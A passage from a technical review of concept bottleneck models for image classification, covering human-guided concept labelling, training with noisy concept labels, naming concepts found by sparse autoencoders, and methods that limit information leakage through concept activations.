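Debole and colleagues built their May 2026 model, VH-CBM ("vision-plus-human-guided"), on this idea. It needs a concept vocabulary, a training set with task labels, and a small subset in which people have also labelled the concepts. Training has three steps:

1. A frozen image encoder, either CLIP's or DINOv3, turns every training image into an embedding.
2. A separate Gaussian process for each concept learns from the labelled embeddings.
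3. The processes compute concept scores for all the training images, and a linear head learns to predict the answer from them.

VH-CBM never compares an image with a concept's name, such as "striped chest", so it avoids CLIP's mistakes about that phrase. It relies only on the encoder to place images of birds with striped chests near one another. If the encoder does not capture a feature, a few labels cannot recover it.

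Some concepts have several options that exclude one another, such as the ten wall colours in Shapes3D. VH-CBM gives each option its own score, combines the scores with a learned matrix A, and applies a softmax, so evidence for a red wall also counts against a blue one. With $s(z)$ for the uncertain scores at embedding z, the probability of option j is an average over their possible values:

$$p(c=j\mid z)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\text{softmax}(A^\top s(z))_j\big]$$

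A Gaussian process predicts numbers, so the yes-or-no labels need converting. Following the same approach as Wang and colleagues, VH-CBM sets a small constant ε, such as 0.01, and gives each option a target of

$$\log a-\tfrac12\log\left(\tfrac1a+1\right)$$

where a is 1 + ε if the option is present and ε if it is not. The targets are then −0.33 and −6.91. This makes the calculation much easier than a true classification model would.

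The head learns by sequential training. For weights W and offsets b, it maximizes

$$\log p(y\mid z)=\log\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\text{softmax}(W^\top A^\top s(z)+b)_y\big]$$

The head therefore receives random draws of each score instead of one fixed value, which should make it rely less on concepts with very uncertain scores. But the scores are still soft and unbounded, so they can still leak. Debole and colleagues measured disentanglement but not leakage, and they left combining VH-CBM with methods that reduce entanglement to future work.

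### Choosing which concepts to label

The variance can also indicate which labels to request next. An earlier paper, *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), proposed requesting labels for the concepts with the highest entropy. The tutorial *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) reports that this reduces the number of labels needed, but only if the uncertainty estimates are good, which they often aren't in ordinary models.

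VH-CBM starts with 40 randomly chosen images in which people have labelled every concept. It then runs five rounds, each requesting as many labels as 60 fully labelled images would need. On CelebA, with 39 concepts, that is 2,340 labels per round. The system draws 95 random images, which give 3,705 image-concept pairs, and requests labels for the 2,340 most uncertain pairs. Drawing the images at random keeps it from requesting all the labels for near-identical images.

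Debole and colleagues conclude that this choice helps, but their final results are mixed. The table shows the concept F1 after all five rounds:

| Dataset | CLIP, random → active | DINOv3, random → active |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.91 → 0.89 |
| CelebA | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.67 → 0.65 |
| Skin lesions | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.70 → 0.66 |
| CUB | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.89 → 0.89 |

Actively choosing which pairs to label gave slightly better concepts on every dataset with CLIP but on none with DINOv3. Large gains were unlikely anyway, because the system requests labels for 63% of the pairs it considers and skips only the most certain ones.

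### Results with 340 labelled images

After the last round, VH-CBM has used as many labels as 340 fully labelled images contain. The next table compares its concept F1 with that of the best VLM-labelled CBM, which uses no human labels, and of ordinary CBMs trained on the same number of labels or on all of them:

| Dataset | Share of images labelled | Best VLM-labelled CBM | Ordinary CBM, 340 images | VH-CBM (CLIP / DINOv3) | Ordinary CBM, all labels |
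|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.7% | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.89 | 0.86 |

The gains over VLM labels are large on Shapes3D and the skin lesions. On CUB, the best competitor is VLG-CBM, and VH-CBM gains only 0.03 with CLIP's embeddings. Labelling those 340 birds also took about 38,000 judgements, one for each of the 112 concepts in each photograph.

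Labels are unusually easy to spread from a few photographs to the rest in CUB. A random sample of 340 photographs covers about 165 of the 200 species, and one labelled photograph gives the correct labels for its whole species. The Gaussian processes can therefore do well just by recognising species.

VH-CBM also predicted species better than the ordinary CBM trained on all the human labels, with a task F1 of 0.80 using CLIP and 0.88 using DINOv3, compared with 0.69. Much of this improvement probably comes from the encoders, since the ordinary CBM uses a different network. The ordinary CBM's concepts still ranked the photographs better, with an AUC of 0.97 compared with 0.92 and 0.94 for VH-CBM.

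The fairest comparison is with a *linear probe*, a linear classifier for each concept trained on the same embeddings. VH-CBM predicted concepts more accurately than the probe in six of eight combinations of dataset and encoder. With DINOv3, the probe did as well or slightly better on CelebA and the skin lesions, presumably because a straight boundary already separates those concepts. When both methods used randomly chosen labels, VH-CBM was more accurate in only four of the eight combinations by the end of labeling, but in more of them when there were fewer labels.

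VH-CBM's clearest advantage over the probe is calibration. Debole and colleagues measure calibration error without bins. They sort the predictions by activation, keep a running total of the differences between outcome and prediction, and divide the range of that total by the number of predictions. VH-CBM's error was between 0.02 and 0.04 on all four datasets. With CLIP's embeddings, the probe's error was 0.02 on Shapes3D and 0.07 on the skin lesions, but 0.23 on CUB and 0.28 on CelebA.

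Even the CBMs trained on all the human labels had errors of 0.32 or more. One of them had nearly perfect concepts on Shapes3D, so its activations were probably not on a probability scale. These larger errors are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the concepts.

### When the human labels are wrong

VH-CBM's "expert" labels came from the datasets. Real annotators make mistakes, and a method that spreads each label to similar images also spreads the mistakes. In the rabbit example, labelling a second rabbit as a counterexample lowered the new rabbit's probability to 0.37.

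Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied wrong labels in ordinary CBMs by flipping each concept label with a fixed probability. With clean labels, their independently trained CBM for CUB had a concept accuracy of 96.5% and a task accuracy of 74.3%. The table shows what happened as they flipped more labels:

| Labels flipped | Independent: concepts | Independent: species | Joint: concepts | Joint: species |
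|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 85.9% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 67.6% | 59.8% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 57.3% | 50.1% |

The joint model kept much of its task accuracy while its concept predictions became nearly useless. About 80% of CUB's concept labels are "absent", so a model that always answered "absent" would have predicted concepts more accurately than the joint model at every noise level of 20% or more.

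In the independent model, the errors also damaged the head, which learns directly from the labels. Correcting every concept gave 99.8% task accuracy after training on clean labels, but 53.1% after training with 40% of the labels flipped.

This seems to contradict Schmalwasser and colleagues' finding that 25% random errors did almost no harm, but they used simple synthetic images and trained only a linear layer on a frozen network. Park and colleagues retrained the whole network, which has enough capacity to memorise individual wrong labels.

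The damage was also uneven. About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average, and Park and colleagues call these "susceptible". With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the head were all susceptible.

Park and colleagues suspect that these concepts are more ambiguous, but a simpler explanation may be that the model drifts towards predicting "absent". It would then fail on the concepts a species has, which are often the ones that identify it, and do very well on the rest. About 20% of the labels are "present", which is close to the share of susceptible concepts.

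The researchers also tested labels from ChatGPT, giving it the name of each species and asking which of CUB's concepts apply. Its answers had a similarity of only 21.8% to the human labels, yet a CBM trained on them reached 68.5% task accuracy, higher than one trained on labels with 10% random errors. ChatGPT labelled each species as a whole, so its mistakes were the same for every photograph of a species. Labels with consistent mistakes still distinguish one species from another, so the mistakes hurt the learned concepts far more than the species predictions.

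### Training that tolerates wrong labels

The main remedy that Park and colleagues test is *sharpness-aware minimization*, which looks for weights w whose loss L stays low when the weights change slightly:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ L(w+\epsilon)$$

Each training step first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights. In a simplified two-layer model, the researchers show that this penalises large weights and activations, which limits the influence of wrong labels.

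On CUB, the method raised task accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% with 20% of labels flipped, from 23.3% to 28.5% with 30%, and from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40%. The gain was similar with clean labels (74.3% to 79.0%), so the method seems to improve training in general more than it repairs the damage from noise. It predicted concepts more accurately than two standard remedies, label smoothing and symmetric cross-entropy, although symmetric cross-entropy matched its task accuracy at 30% noise. Correcting the most uncertain concepts at prediction time (discussed in a later section) recovered much more accuracy.

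Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, change the loss instead. Their *concept preference optimization* (CPO) assumes only that a recorded label is better than the model's own guess. For each concept, it draws a guess c′ from the model's predicted probabilities and compares it with the recorded label c:

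$$L_{CPO}=-\mathbb{E}_{c'}\big[\log\sigma\big(\log p(c\mid x)-\log p(c'\mid x)\big)\big]$$

σ is the sigmoid function. If the guess equals the label, the model learns nothing from that label. If they differ, the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, −log p(c|x). If p is the probability of the recorded label, the guess differs with probability 1 − p, so the average gradient shrinks from 1 − p to (1 − p)².

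Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels change this gradient less than they change the gradient of cross-entropy. This is weaker support than it seems, because halving the cross-entropy loss would have the same effect. When the model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.1, the gradient is 0.81, compared with 0.9 for cross-entropy. When it gives a correct label a probability of 0.9, the gradient is 0.01, compared with 0.1, so the wrong label has more relative influence than it does under cross-entropy.

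Training settles at a different point under CPO than under cross-entropy. If 20% of the labels for a group of similar images are wrong, cross-entropy training settles at a probability of 0.8 for the true value. Under CPO, the opposing gradients balance when 0.8(1 − p)² = 0.2p², which gives p = 0.67. These less extreme activations may help the model avoid memorising errors.

The experiments are more encouraging. Without added noise, CPO raised the task accuracy of a jointly trained CBM on CUB from 75.3% to 80.0% and its concept AUC from 0.937 to 0.952. Across three datasets and two designs, it improved task accuracy in all six comparisons but lowered concept AUC in three.

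In a more realistic test, the researchers used the confidence ratings from CUB's original annotators, flipping 10% of the labels with the highest rating and 40% of those with the lowest. CPO then reached 79.3% task accuracy and a concept AUC of 0.913, compared with 73.3% and 0.876 for cross-entropy. With CPO, the noise lowered task accuracy by less than one point but lowered concept AUC by 0.039.

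## Finding concepts inside a trained model and naming them afterwards

Better labels cannot help if no image shows the concept or the network does not represent it. De Santis and colleagues found that the vocabularies a language model wrote for skin lesions included "warm to the touch" and "medical report". Several CBM methods therefore start from a trained network, look for directions in its embedding space that carry information, name those directions, and only then build the bottleneck.

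### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in an embedding is hard to name because it often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more features than it has numbers to hold them, so each feature is a direction that runs across many numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It turns an embedding a into a list h of *unit* activations, usually longer than a, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list:

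$$h=\text{ReLU}\big(W_E^\top(a-b)+b_E\big)\qquad\qquad \hat a=b+\sum_j h_j\,d_j$$

Each unit j has its own direction $d_j$, and $h_j$ is the amount of that direction in the embedding, which is never negative. Training adjusts the directions and the other weights to minimize

$$L=\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_j h_j$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second makes it costly to use many units at once. Neither needs any labels.

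Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the SAE has three units, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If b is zero, the SAE can rebuild the embedding (1.2, 1.6) exactly using either the first two units, with activations of 1.2 and 1.6, or the third unit alone, with an activation of 2. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for the two units and 0.20 for the single one. If many images have embeddings in this direction, training therefore tends to produce a unit for it. The unit may respond to something people recognise, such as stripes, but the loss does not require this.

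### The nearest word as a name

*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units on CLIP's embeddings of images from the web. Because CLIP puts images and text in the same space, the method could name each unit after whichever of 20,000 common English words had the embedding closest to the unit's direction. The resulting model, DN-CBM, uses the same units for every task and trains only a new linear head for each.

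With one of CLIP's smaller encoders, DN-CBM reached 72.9% on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a linear classifier on the embedding and 67.5% for Label-free CBM. This accuracy is little evidence that the units are named correctly because, as with random concepts, a linear head on the units can nearly match a linear classifier on the embedding if the SAE reconstructs the embeddings well, whatever the units are called.

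To check the names, Rao and colleagues showed 22 people the images that most strongly activated a unit, along with its name. They asked whether the images shared a concept and whether the name described it. The 15 SAE units in the survey scored higher on both questions than nine of CLIP's original neurons. Units whose direction was far from any word did worse, and some had no recognisable concept. That is a concern because the survey drew this group from the 2,000 worst-matched units, about a quarter of all 8,192. The sample of 15 units is also small.

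Some units responded to a clear concept but got a poor name, because the method always picks a word, even if none fits. For example, two units that responded to different kinds of bridge were both named after bridges in general. Adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the word list gave each unit the right name. Removing the word for bridges instead led to the names "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known bridge of each kind.

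Another experiment tested whether the names were good enough to guide changes to a model. The researchers trained a DN-CBM to tell land birds from waterbirds, using photographs in which land birds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water. They limited it to five concepts per class, which for land birds were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic". They then deleted every concept whose name did not refer to a bird. Accuracy on photographs with mixed backgrounds rose from 82.8% to 89.4%, and on waterbirds over land from 57.5% to 71.3%. When they deleted the bird concepts instead, overall accuracy fell to 60.8%. The names were therefore useful for separating bird concepts from background concepts, though a name like "gull" does not explain much about why a bird is a waterbird.

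Rao and colleagues found few fine-grained concepts, such as parts of a bird's body, and suggested training on far more images. De Santis and colleagues found that DN-CBM reached only 38% to 48% accuracy on CUB when about five concepts had to account for each class score.

### A name as a hypothesis

De Santis and colleagues avoid the dependence on CLIP. For their M-CBM (the M stands for "mechanistic"), they train the SAE on a network that has already learned the task, such as recognising birds. They discard rarely active units as long as the remaining ones still allow nearly the same predictions. GPT-4.1 then names each unit based on ten images that strongly activate it, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Half of the non-activating images closely resemble the activating ones, which should make the names more specific. The prompt forbids class names, and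 the researchers merge names with nearly the same meaning.

M-CBM then stops using the units. GPT-4.1 labels about 1,000 images for each name, and a new extractor learns from these labels. De Santis and colleagues do this because they treat a name as only a hypothesis about what the unit does. Suppose a unit responds to dark heads, but GPT-4.1 calls it "black mask across eyes". In DN-CBM, the wrong name would appear beside every activation of the unit. M-CBM instead trains a new activation to detect black masks, so a wrong name loses it a useful concept but doesn't necessarily produce a misleading one.

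This step also weakens the link to the original network. The finished M-CBM explains its own predictions, using concepts that GPT-4.1 has redefined. This qualifies a claim in MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026), where the data scientist Andreas Hotho, who was not involved, praises the approach as a path to explanations more faithful to the model.

The next table shows the accuracy when, on average, five concepts make up 95% of the total contribution to a class score. The table uses a version of VLG-CBM whose detector searches every image for every concept, so the detector's labels do not reveal the class.

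| Dataset | Concepts in M-CBM | M-CBM | VLG-CBM | Label-free CBM | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 278 | 73.7% | 69.1% | 58.1% | 76.7% |
| Skin lesions | 73 | 72.8% | 64.6% | 61.4% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet | 2,648 | 72.2% | – | 62.2% | 76.2% |

De Santis and colleagues tested how much of this accuracy depended on meaningful names by replacing the concept names for CUB with random phrases such as "bird pizza" before GPT-4.1 labelled the images. The real names did better with three to five concepts per prediction, but the random phrases did about as well with ten or more.

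The study includes no human ratings of the names, but it does test GPT-4.1's labels. On 293 of CUB's attributes, these agreed with the human labels 65.9% of the time when GPT-4.1 saw only the attribute's name, and 69.5% when it also saw 25 example images. Asking about one image at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have raised the cost of labelling ImageNet from about $370 to $9,250. The agreement rates are hard to judge, partly because CUB's human labels are noisy. The rates are well above chance if half the images showed the attribute, but typical bird photographs lack most attributes, so always answering "absent" would score higher on them.

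Another test replaced five of the 25 example images with pictures of a different attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly labelled 23% of images with that other attribute as positive, compared with 20% of ordinary images without the named attribute. This difference could be due to chance, so the labels seem to depend more on the name than on the examples. Even the lower error rate is high, though.

### Rebuilding an image from phrases

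*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) also begins with an SAE, but uses it mainly to suggest concepts. For each unit, a VLM describes the 20 images that activate it most, and a language model condenses the descriptions into ten candidate phrases. The language model then scores the phrases from 1 to 10 for being visible, distinctive and unrelated to the background, and the method keeps those that score above 6.

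The next step selects phrases by how well they can reconstruct CLIP's image embeddings. If $v_i$ is the embedding of image i and $t_j$ that of phrase j, the aim is to find the set C that minimizes

$$\sum_i\ \min_{\beta_i}\ \Big\|v_i-\sum_{j\in C}\beta_{ij}\,t_j\Big\|^2$$

There are too many possible sets of phrases to try them all, so the method adds one phrase at a time, choosing whichever reduces the error most. It skips any phrase whose embedding is a combination of the embeddings already chosen. To classify an image, it writes the image's embedding as a weighted sum of the chosen phrases' embeddings, discards the remainder, and uses the weights as concept activations.

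These activations are hard to read as "present" or "absent". Suppose an image has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and the phrases "striped chest" and "brown bird" have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The image's cosine similarity is 0.6 to the first phrase and 0.96 to the second. But reconstructing the image's embedding exactly from the two phrase embeddings requires a weight of −0.47 on "striped chest" and 1.33 on "brown bird". The negative weight corrects for the overlap between the phrases and does not mean that the bird lacks stripes. With a different second phrase in the vocabulary, the weight on "striped chest" could have been positive.

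On 11 datasets, the method averaged 87.0% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings and 85.7% for LaBo. The small loss relative to the linear classifier is unsurprising. Gong and colleagues call the decomposition sparse, but their settings allow at least 650 non-zero weights per image, and the embeddings have only 768 numbers. With that many independent phrases, even meaningless ones could reconstruct most of an embedding. In a separate test on three datasets, accuracy nearly levelled off at about 300 concepts, and 50 gave reasonable results.

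The human evidence is more useful. Gong and colleagues asked 39 volunteers to rate explanations for correctly classified images from five datasets. The volunteers judged whether the concepts were visible, whether they described the image, and whether they had a causal link to the prediction. On average, the method scored higher than LaBo on all three questions, and higher than a version without the language model's scoring step. But it scored lower than LaBo on photographs of food. The researchers suspect that the VLM struggled to describe a dish without naming it, while LaBo's concepts listed ingredients and cooking methods.

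The descriptions may also include details that the VLM did not get from the image. For birds, the prompt instructs the VLM to give the species and its identifying features, then to write a summary without the name, so the summary could draw on what the VLM learned about the species in training. Some of the published explanations are also odd. For example, one of the top concepts for a Tibetan terrier was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes".

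### Adding concepts where the bottleneck falls short

Thousands of concepts are too many for a person to check. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, try to keep only those that a task needs. They first train an ordinary classifier, the *teacher*, on a frozen network's embeddings. An SAE with 8,192 units, which they fine-tune to preserve the teacher's predictions, supplies the candidates. AnyBottle then builds its bottleneck in rounds:

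1. Fit the concepts chosen so far to the teacher's outputs, and record the remaining error for each image and class.
2. In the images with the largest errors, find the regions that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck.
3. Make a shortlist of the units that are most active in those regions.
4. Add the unit that best accounts for the remaining error, and retrain the head.

If $c_j$ lists the activations of unit j on all images and R holds the remaining errors, the score in the last step is

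$$s_j=\frac{\|c_j^\top R\|}{\|c_j\|}$$

Suppose the bottleneck's score for "chainsaw" is too low by 0.9 and 0.8 on two pictures of chainsaws, and correct on two pictures of golf balls. A unit with an activation of 1 on the chainsaws and 0 on the golf balls gets 1.7/√2 = 1.20. A unit with an activation of 1 on all four gets 1.7/2 = 0.85. On a set of everyday objects, AnyBottle added a unit for toothed chains in round 11, which improved its recognition of chainsaws.

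The rounds end when the bottleneck is about as accurate as the teacher or stops improving. A last training step gives the head only the first few concepts, varying how many, so it learns to predict from any number of them. At prediction time, the model can stop adding concepts once its confidence is high enough. It needed two concepts to identify one gorilla with 90% confidence, and 14 to identify a polar bear with 95% confidence.

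The table shows the size of the final vocabulary and the difference in accuracy from the teacher, in percentage points:

| Task | Classes | Concepts | Difference from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Vehicles and machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

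Stammer and colleagues see the varying counts as a sign that harder tasks get more concepts. The choice of network probably matters too. M-CBM used only 73 concepts for the same seven types of skin lesion, but it applied its SAE to a network trained on lesions, while AnyBottle used a general one. Before its SAE was fine-tuned, AnyBottle's accuracy on lesions was 12.4 points below the teacher's.

How strongly a concept is activated also seems to carry information beyond whether it is present. With the activations reduced to zeros and ones, the bottleneck for dog breeds needed 89 concepts instead of 37.

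A short list makes more careful naming practical. AnyBottle uses MAIA, an automated agent that can generate or edit images to test, for example, whether a unit responds to colour or shape. MAIA still makes mistakes, such as naming one unit "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet" although several of the images that activated the unit seemed to show a chainsaw handle. Stammer and colleagues recommend that people review the names, but they did not run such a review and describe checking MAIA's names as an open problem.

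Text descriptions of the concepts were tested with two language models. One described a concept from the documents that activated it most, and the other used only that description to predict the concept's activation on new documents. For news articles, the correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.47 for AnyBottle's 94 concepts and 0.33 for the full set of SAE units. For sentences from medical abstracts, it was 0.53 and 0.45. The descriptions of the selected concepts were therefore more informative, but they left most of the variation in activation unexplained. With a smaller language model as the teacher, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.15.

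### What discovery gains and what it costs

The main argument for discovered concepts is that the network can detect them. In De Santis and colleagues' study, M-CBM's extractor predicted its own concepts on new bird photographs with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for VLG-CBM. But each model was scored against its own machine labels, and GPT-4.1, which labelled images for M-CBM, may label more consistently than Grounding DINO, which labelled them for VLG-CBM. Much of M-CBM's apparent advantage came from GPT-4.1. When the researchers used an open model, InternVL3.5, for both naming and labelling, M-CBM's AUC fell to 0.74 on birds and from 0.81 to 0.74 on skin lesions, where VLG-CBM scored 0.73.

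Gong and colleagues offer more direct support. Their CBMs were less accurate when the concepts came from an image encoder other than the CBM's own, as one would expect if each encoder captures different features.

But users lose control over the vocabulary. A dermatologist may want a model to detect the blue-white veil of some melanomas, but an SAE may have no unit for it, and AnyBottle cannot add a concept that its SAE lacks. The vocabulary also depends on the model that names the concepts. For the same bird network, InternVL3.5 produced more generic names than GPT-4.1, so more of them merged, leaving 195 concepts instead of 278. On ImageNet, switching from GPT-4.1 to InternVL3.5 lowered M-CBM's accuracy from 72.2% to 56.8%.

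Wrong names are hard to detect because discovered concepts rarely come with true labels. For example, M-CBM linked harmless moles to several concepts about skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 misread the highlighting in the example images, but the network may also have relied on the surrounding skin. Renaming the concepts would fix the first problem, but the second would require a new model. Similarly, if AnyBottle's teacher relies on a misleading background, the bottleneck will select concepts that reproduce the mistake, although a person may notice it more easily in a list of 34 concepts.

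Rao and colleagues made one comparison with human labels, using photographs of scenes and their 102 labelled attributes as the list of possible concept names. They measured agreement by dividing the number of attributes that the labels and the model had in common by the number that appeared in either. On these attributes, which people had chosen in advance, the discovered concepts scored 18.3%, slightly worse than the 22.0% for CLIP's plain similarity scores.

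A model can also leave its concepts unnamed. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) finds directions by matrix factorisation, a method related to SAEs, and represents each one by the image crops that match it best. On ImageNet, the model has 3,000 concepts but uses only about 42 for each image, while Label-free CBM uses more than 4,200. For one concept, whose crops showed saw blades, erasing the blade from a photograph reduced the concept's similarity to the image from about 0.5 to 0.25. Using crops avoids wrong names, but users have to work out for themselves what each concept's crops have in common.

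## Training concepts to carry only their own information

Better names and more labels do not prevent leakage, so several training methods restrict what an activation can carry.

### What hard concepts lose

The simplest restriction is to pass only zeros and ones to the prediction head. In the OR example, the leaky activation of 0.4 and the clean 0.1 both become 0, so the head receives the same input for both. Extra information can then reach the head only through the extractor's mistakes. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tries to prevent this too by dropping the separate head and training the concept predictions directly on the class label. However, this gives the concept predictions a training signal from the label, which they are not supposed to encode.

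A cut-off also discards uncertainty that can help predict the class. Lockhart and colleagues built a toy dataset in which the concept is clear for every point of one class and ambiguous for every point of the other. A classifier given hard concept values was 52% accurate. Repeating each hard prediction with random neurons switched off and averaging the results raised accuracy to 95%, because the repeated predictions disagreed on the ambiguous points. Averaging soft predictions in the same way did not stop leakage. Accuracy was still 84% on their dataset of four clouds, where the concept does not help to predict the answer.

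They regard the averaged votes as free of leakage. But by the definition given earlier, the votes leak in the ambiguous dataset if the true concept is equally common in both classes, because they then carry more information about the class than the concept does. A method that keeps all uncertainty therefore cannot remove all leakage.

### Predicting one concept after another

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) preserves the uncertainty in concept predictions in another way. Its hard CBM samples 200 binary concept vectors from the extractor's probabilities and averages the head's outputs over them. The head is trained only on true concept values, so it does not learn to use extra information encoded in the probabilities.

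Drawing each concept independently works badly when concepts depend on each other. Suppose the extractor has narrowed a wing's colour to either red or orange, and gives each a probability of 0.5. Independent draws would then put both colours in a quarter of the lists and neither in another quarter. The head was not trained on any such birds. Soft CBMs can learn to use the two probabilities together, which is one reason they often predict the answer better.

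The remedy is an *autoregressive* extractor, which predicts each concept from the image and the concepts it has already drawn:

$$\log p(c\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(c_k\mid x,\,c_1,\dots,c_{k-1})$$

The model can now set the probability of "orange wing" to 0 if it has already drawn "red wing", and to 1 if it hasn't, so every list contains exactly one colour.

Corrections need an extra step, because a user may correct a concept that comes late in the order. The model fixes the corrected concepts, draws the others as usual, and gives each list the weight

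$$w=\prod_{k\in I}p(c_k\mid x,\,c_1,\dots,c_{k-1})$$

where I is the set of corrected concepts. If the user marks the wing as orange, every list that already contains "red wing" gets a weight of 0. The correction to "orange" therefore also removes "red", although the model draws "red" first.

The table shows the results on CUB. Concept accuracy here is the share of photographs for which the model gets all 112 concepts right.

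| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint training (λ = 0.1) | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint training (λ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model nearly matched the best soft model at predicting species, and it responded best to corrections. Leakage, which Havasi and colleagues blame for the soft models' poor concepts, cannot be the whole explanation. The soft independent model's extractor learns from concept labels alone, as the hard model's does, but it did much worse. The researchers trained the soft models for 60 passes through the data and the hard one for 150, which may account for the difference. On hospital records, where both had 20 passes, both got all the concepts right 38.7% of the time.

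CUB also suits the autoregressive method unusually well. Each species has one set of labels, so there are at most 200 valid lists of concepts, and getting a whole list right is almost the same as identifying the species. The gains were smaller on the hospital records, where the task is to predict a patient's warning score from concepts such as "severe fever". The share of fully correct lists rose from 38.7% to 41.0%, and accuracy on the score rose from 46.6% to 48.5%. Each pass through the data took about six times as long.

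The method learns which combinations of concepts occur, so it needs labels for all concepts together. It will also learn accidental combinations. If nearly all red fruit in the training images is round, drawing "red" will make "round" more likely for a red fruit of any shape. Both datasets had complete concept vocabularies. When concepts are missing, a hard CBM loses accuracy unless it gets the missing information another way, such as through a side channel.

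### Disentanglement was not enough

*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) tried to separate the concepts inside the activations. Its model is a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Concept labels tie some of these numbers to named concepts, and a penalty discourages the model from mixing them. With the same number of labels, the model produced activations that matched the true factors behind the images better than an ordinary CBM's in 13 of 15 comparisons.

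The leakage test was a version of the digit experiment described earlier. The models learned the concepts "4" and "5" from images of those digits, and a classifier then used the activations to tell whether other digits were odd or even. Leakage was scored from 0% (guessing) to 100% (perfect accuracy). The ordinary CBM scored 28% and the GlanceNet 2%, but the GlanceNet's low score came from rejecting unfamiliar images, which can be sensible, and not from cleaner concepts. The GlanceNet had a step that detects images unlike its training data and gives them a random answer. This step rejected about 85% of the test images, and without it leakage was about 30%.

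The design assumes that the factors behind the images are separate from one another. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) adds that these factors may not be the concepts a user has in mind, and that GlanceNets still need a fair number of labels.

### Why predicting a concept is not a bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes leakage to the training objective. The concept loss rewards an activation for containing all the information about its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. In principle, a single activation could encode the entire image and still predict its concept perfectly.

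Suppose a CBM passes logits to its head, and a concept is absent from two photographs. The extractor outputs −4 for one and −8 for the other. The concept losses are only 0.018 and 0.0003, so the concept loss does little to change either output. But the head can distinguish −4 from −8, so the extractor can use the difference to encode the species.

Their *Minimal CBM* adds a penalty on the missing quantity, which is the information that the activation Ĉⱼ carries about the image X once the true concept Cⱼ is known:

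$$I(\hat C_j;\,X\mid C_j)$$

In the OR example, this quantity is 0 for the clean activation and 0.5 bits for the leaky one, because the leaky one still takes two equally likely values when c₁ is absent. If the quantity is 0, both forms of leakage disappear. All of the activation's information about the answer and the other concepts comes from the image, so the activation then carries no more information about them than the true concept does.

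### From information to a squared distance

Computing this quantity directly would require knowing how the activations are distributed over all images with the same concept value. Almudévar and colleagues replace this unknown distribution p(ĉⱼ|cⱼ) with a simple one, q(ĉⱼ|cⱼ), which they choose in advance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, measures how much one distribution differs from another and is never negative. It gives

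$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\hat c_j|x)\,\|\,q(\hat c_j|c_j))\big]=I(\hat C_j;X\mid C_j)+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\hat c_j|c_j)\,\|\,q(\hat c_j|c_j))\big]$$

The left-hand side is therefore at least as large as the leaked information, and training can push it down.

The researchers add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each activation, and centre q on 3 when a yes-or-no concept is present and on −3 when it is absent, with the same spread. The divergence then reduces to half a squared distance:

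$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\big(g_j(x)-m_j\big)^2,\qquad m_j=\begin{cases}3&\text{if the concept is present}\\-3&\text{if it is absent}\end{cases}$$

For the two photographs above, the penalty is 0.5 at −4 and 12.5 at −8, so the extractor can no longer use such a large gap cheaply. The noise blurs whatever small differences remain. The complete loss is

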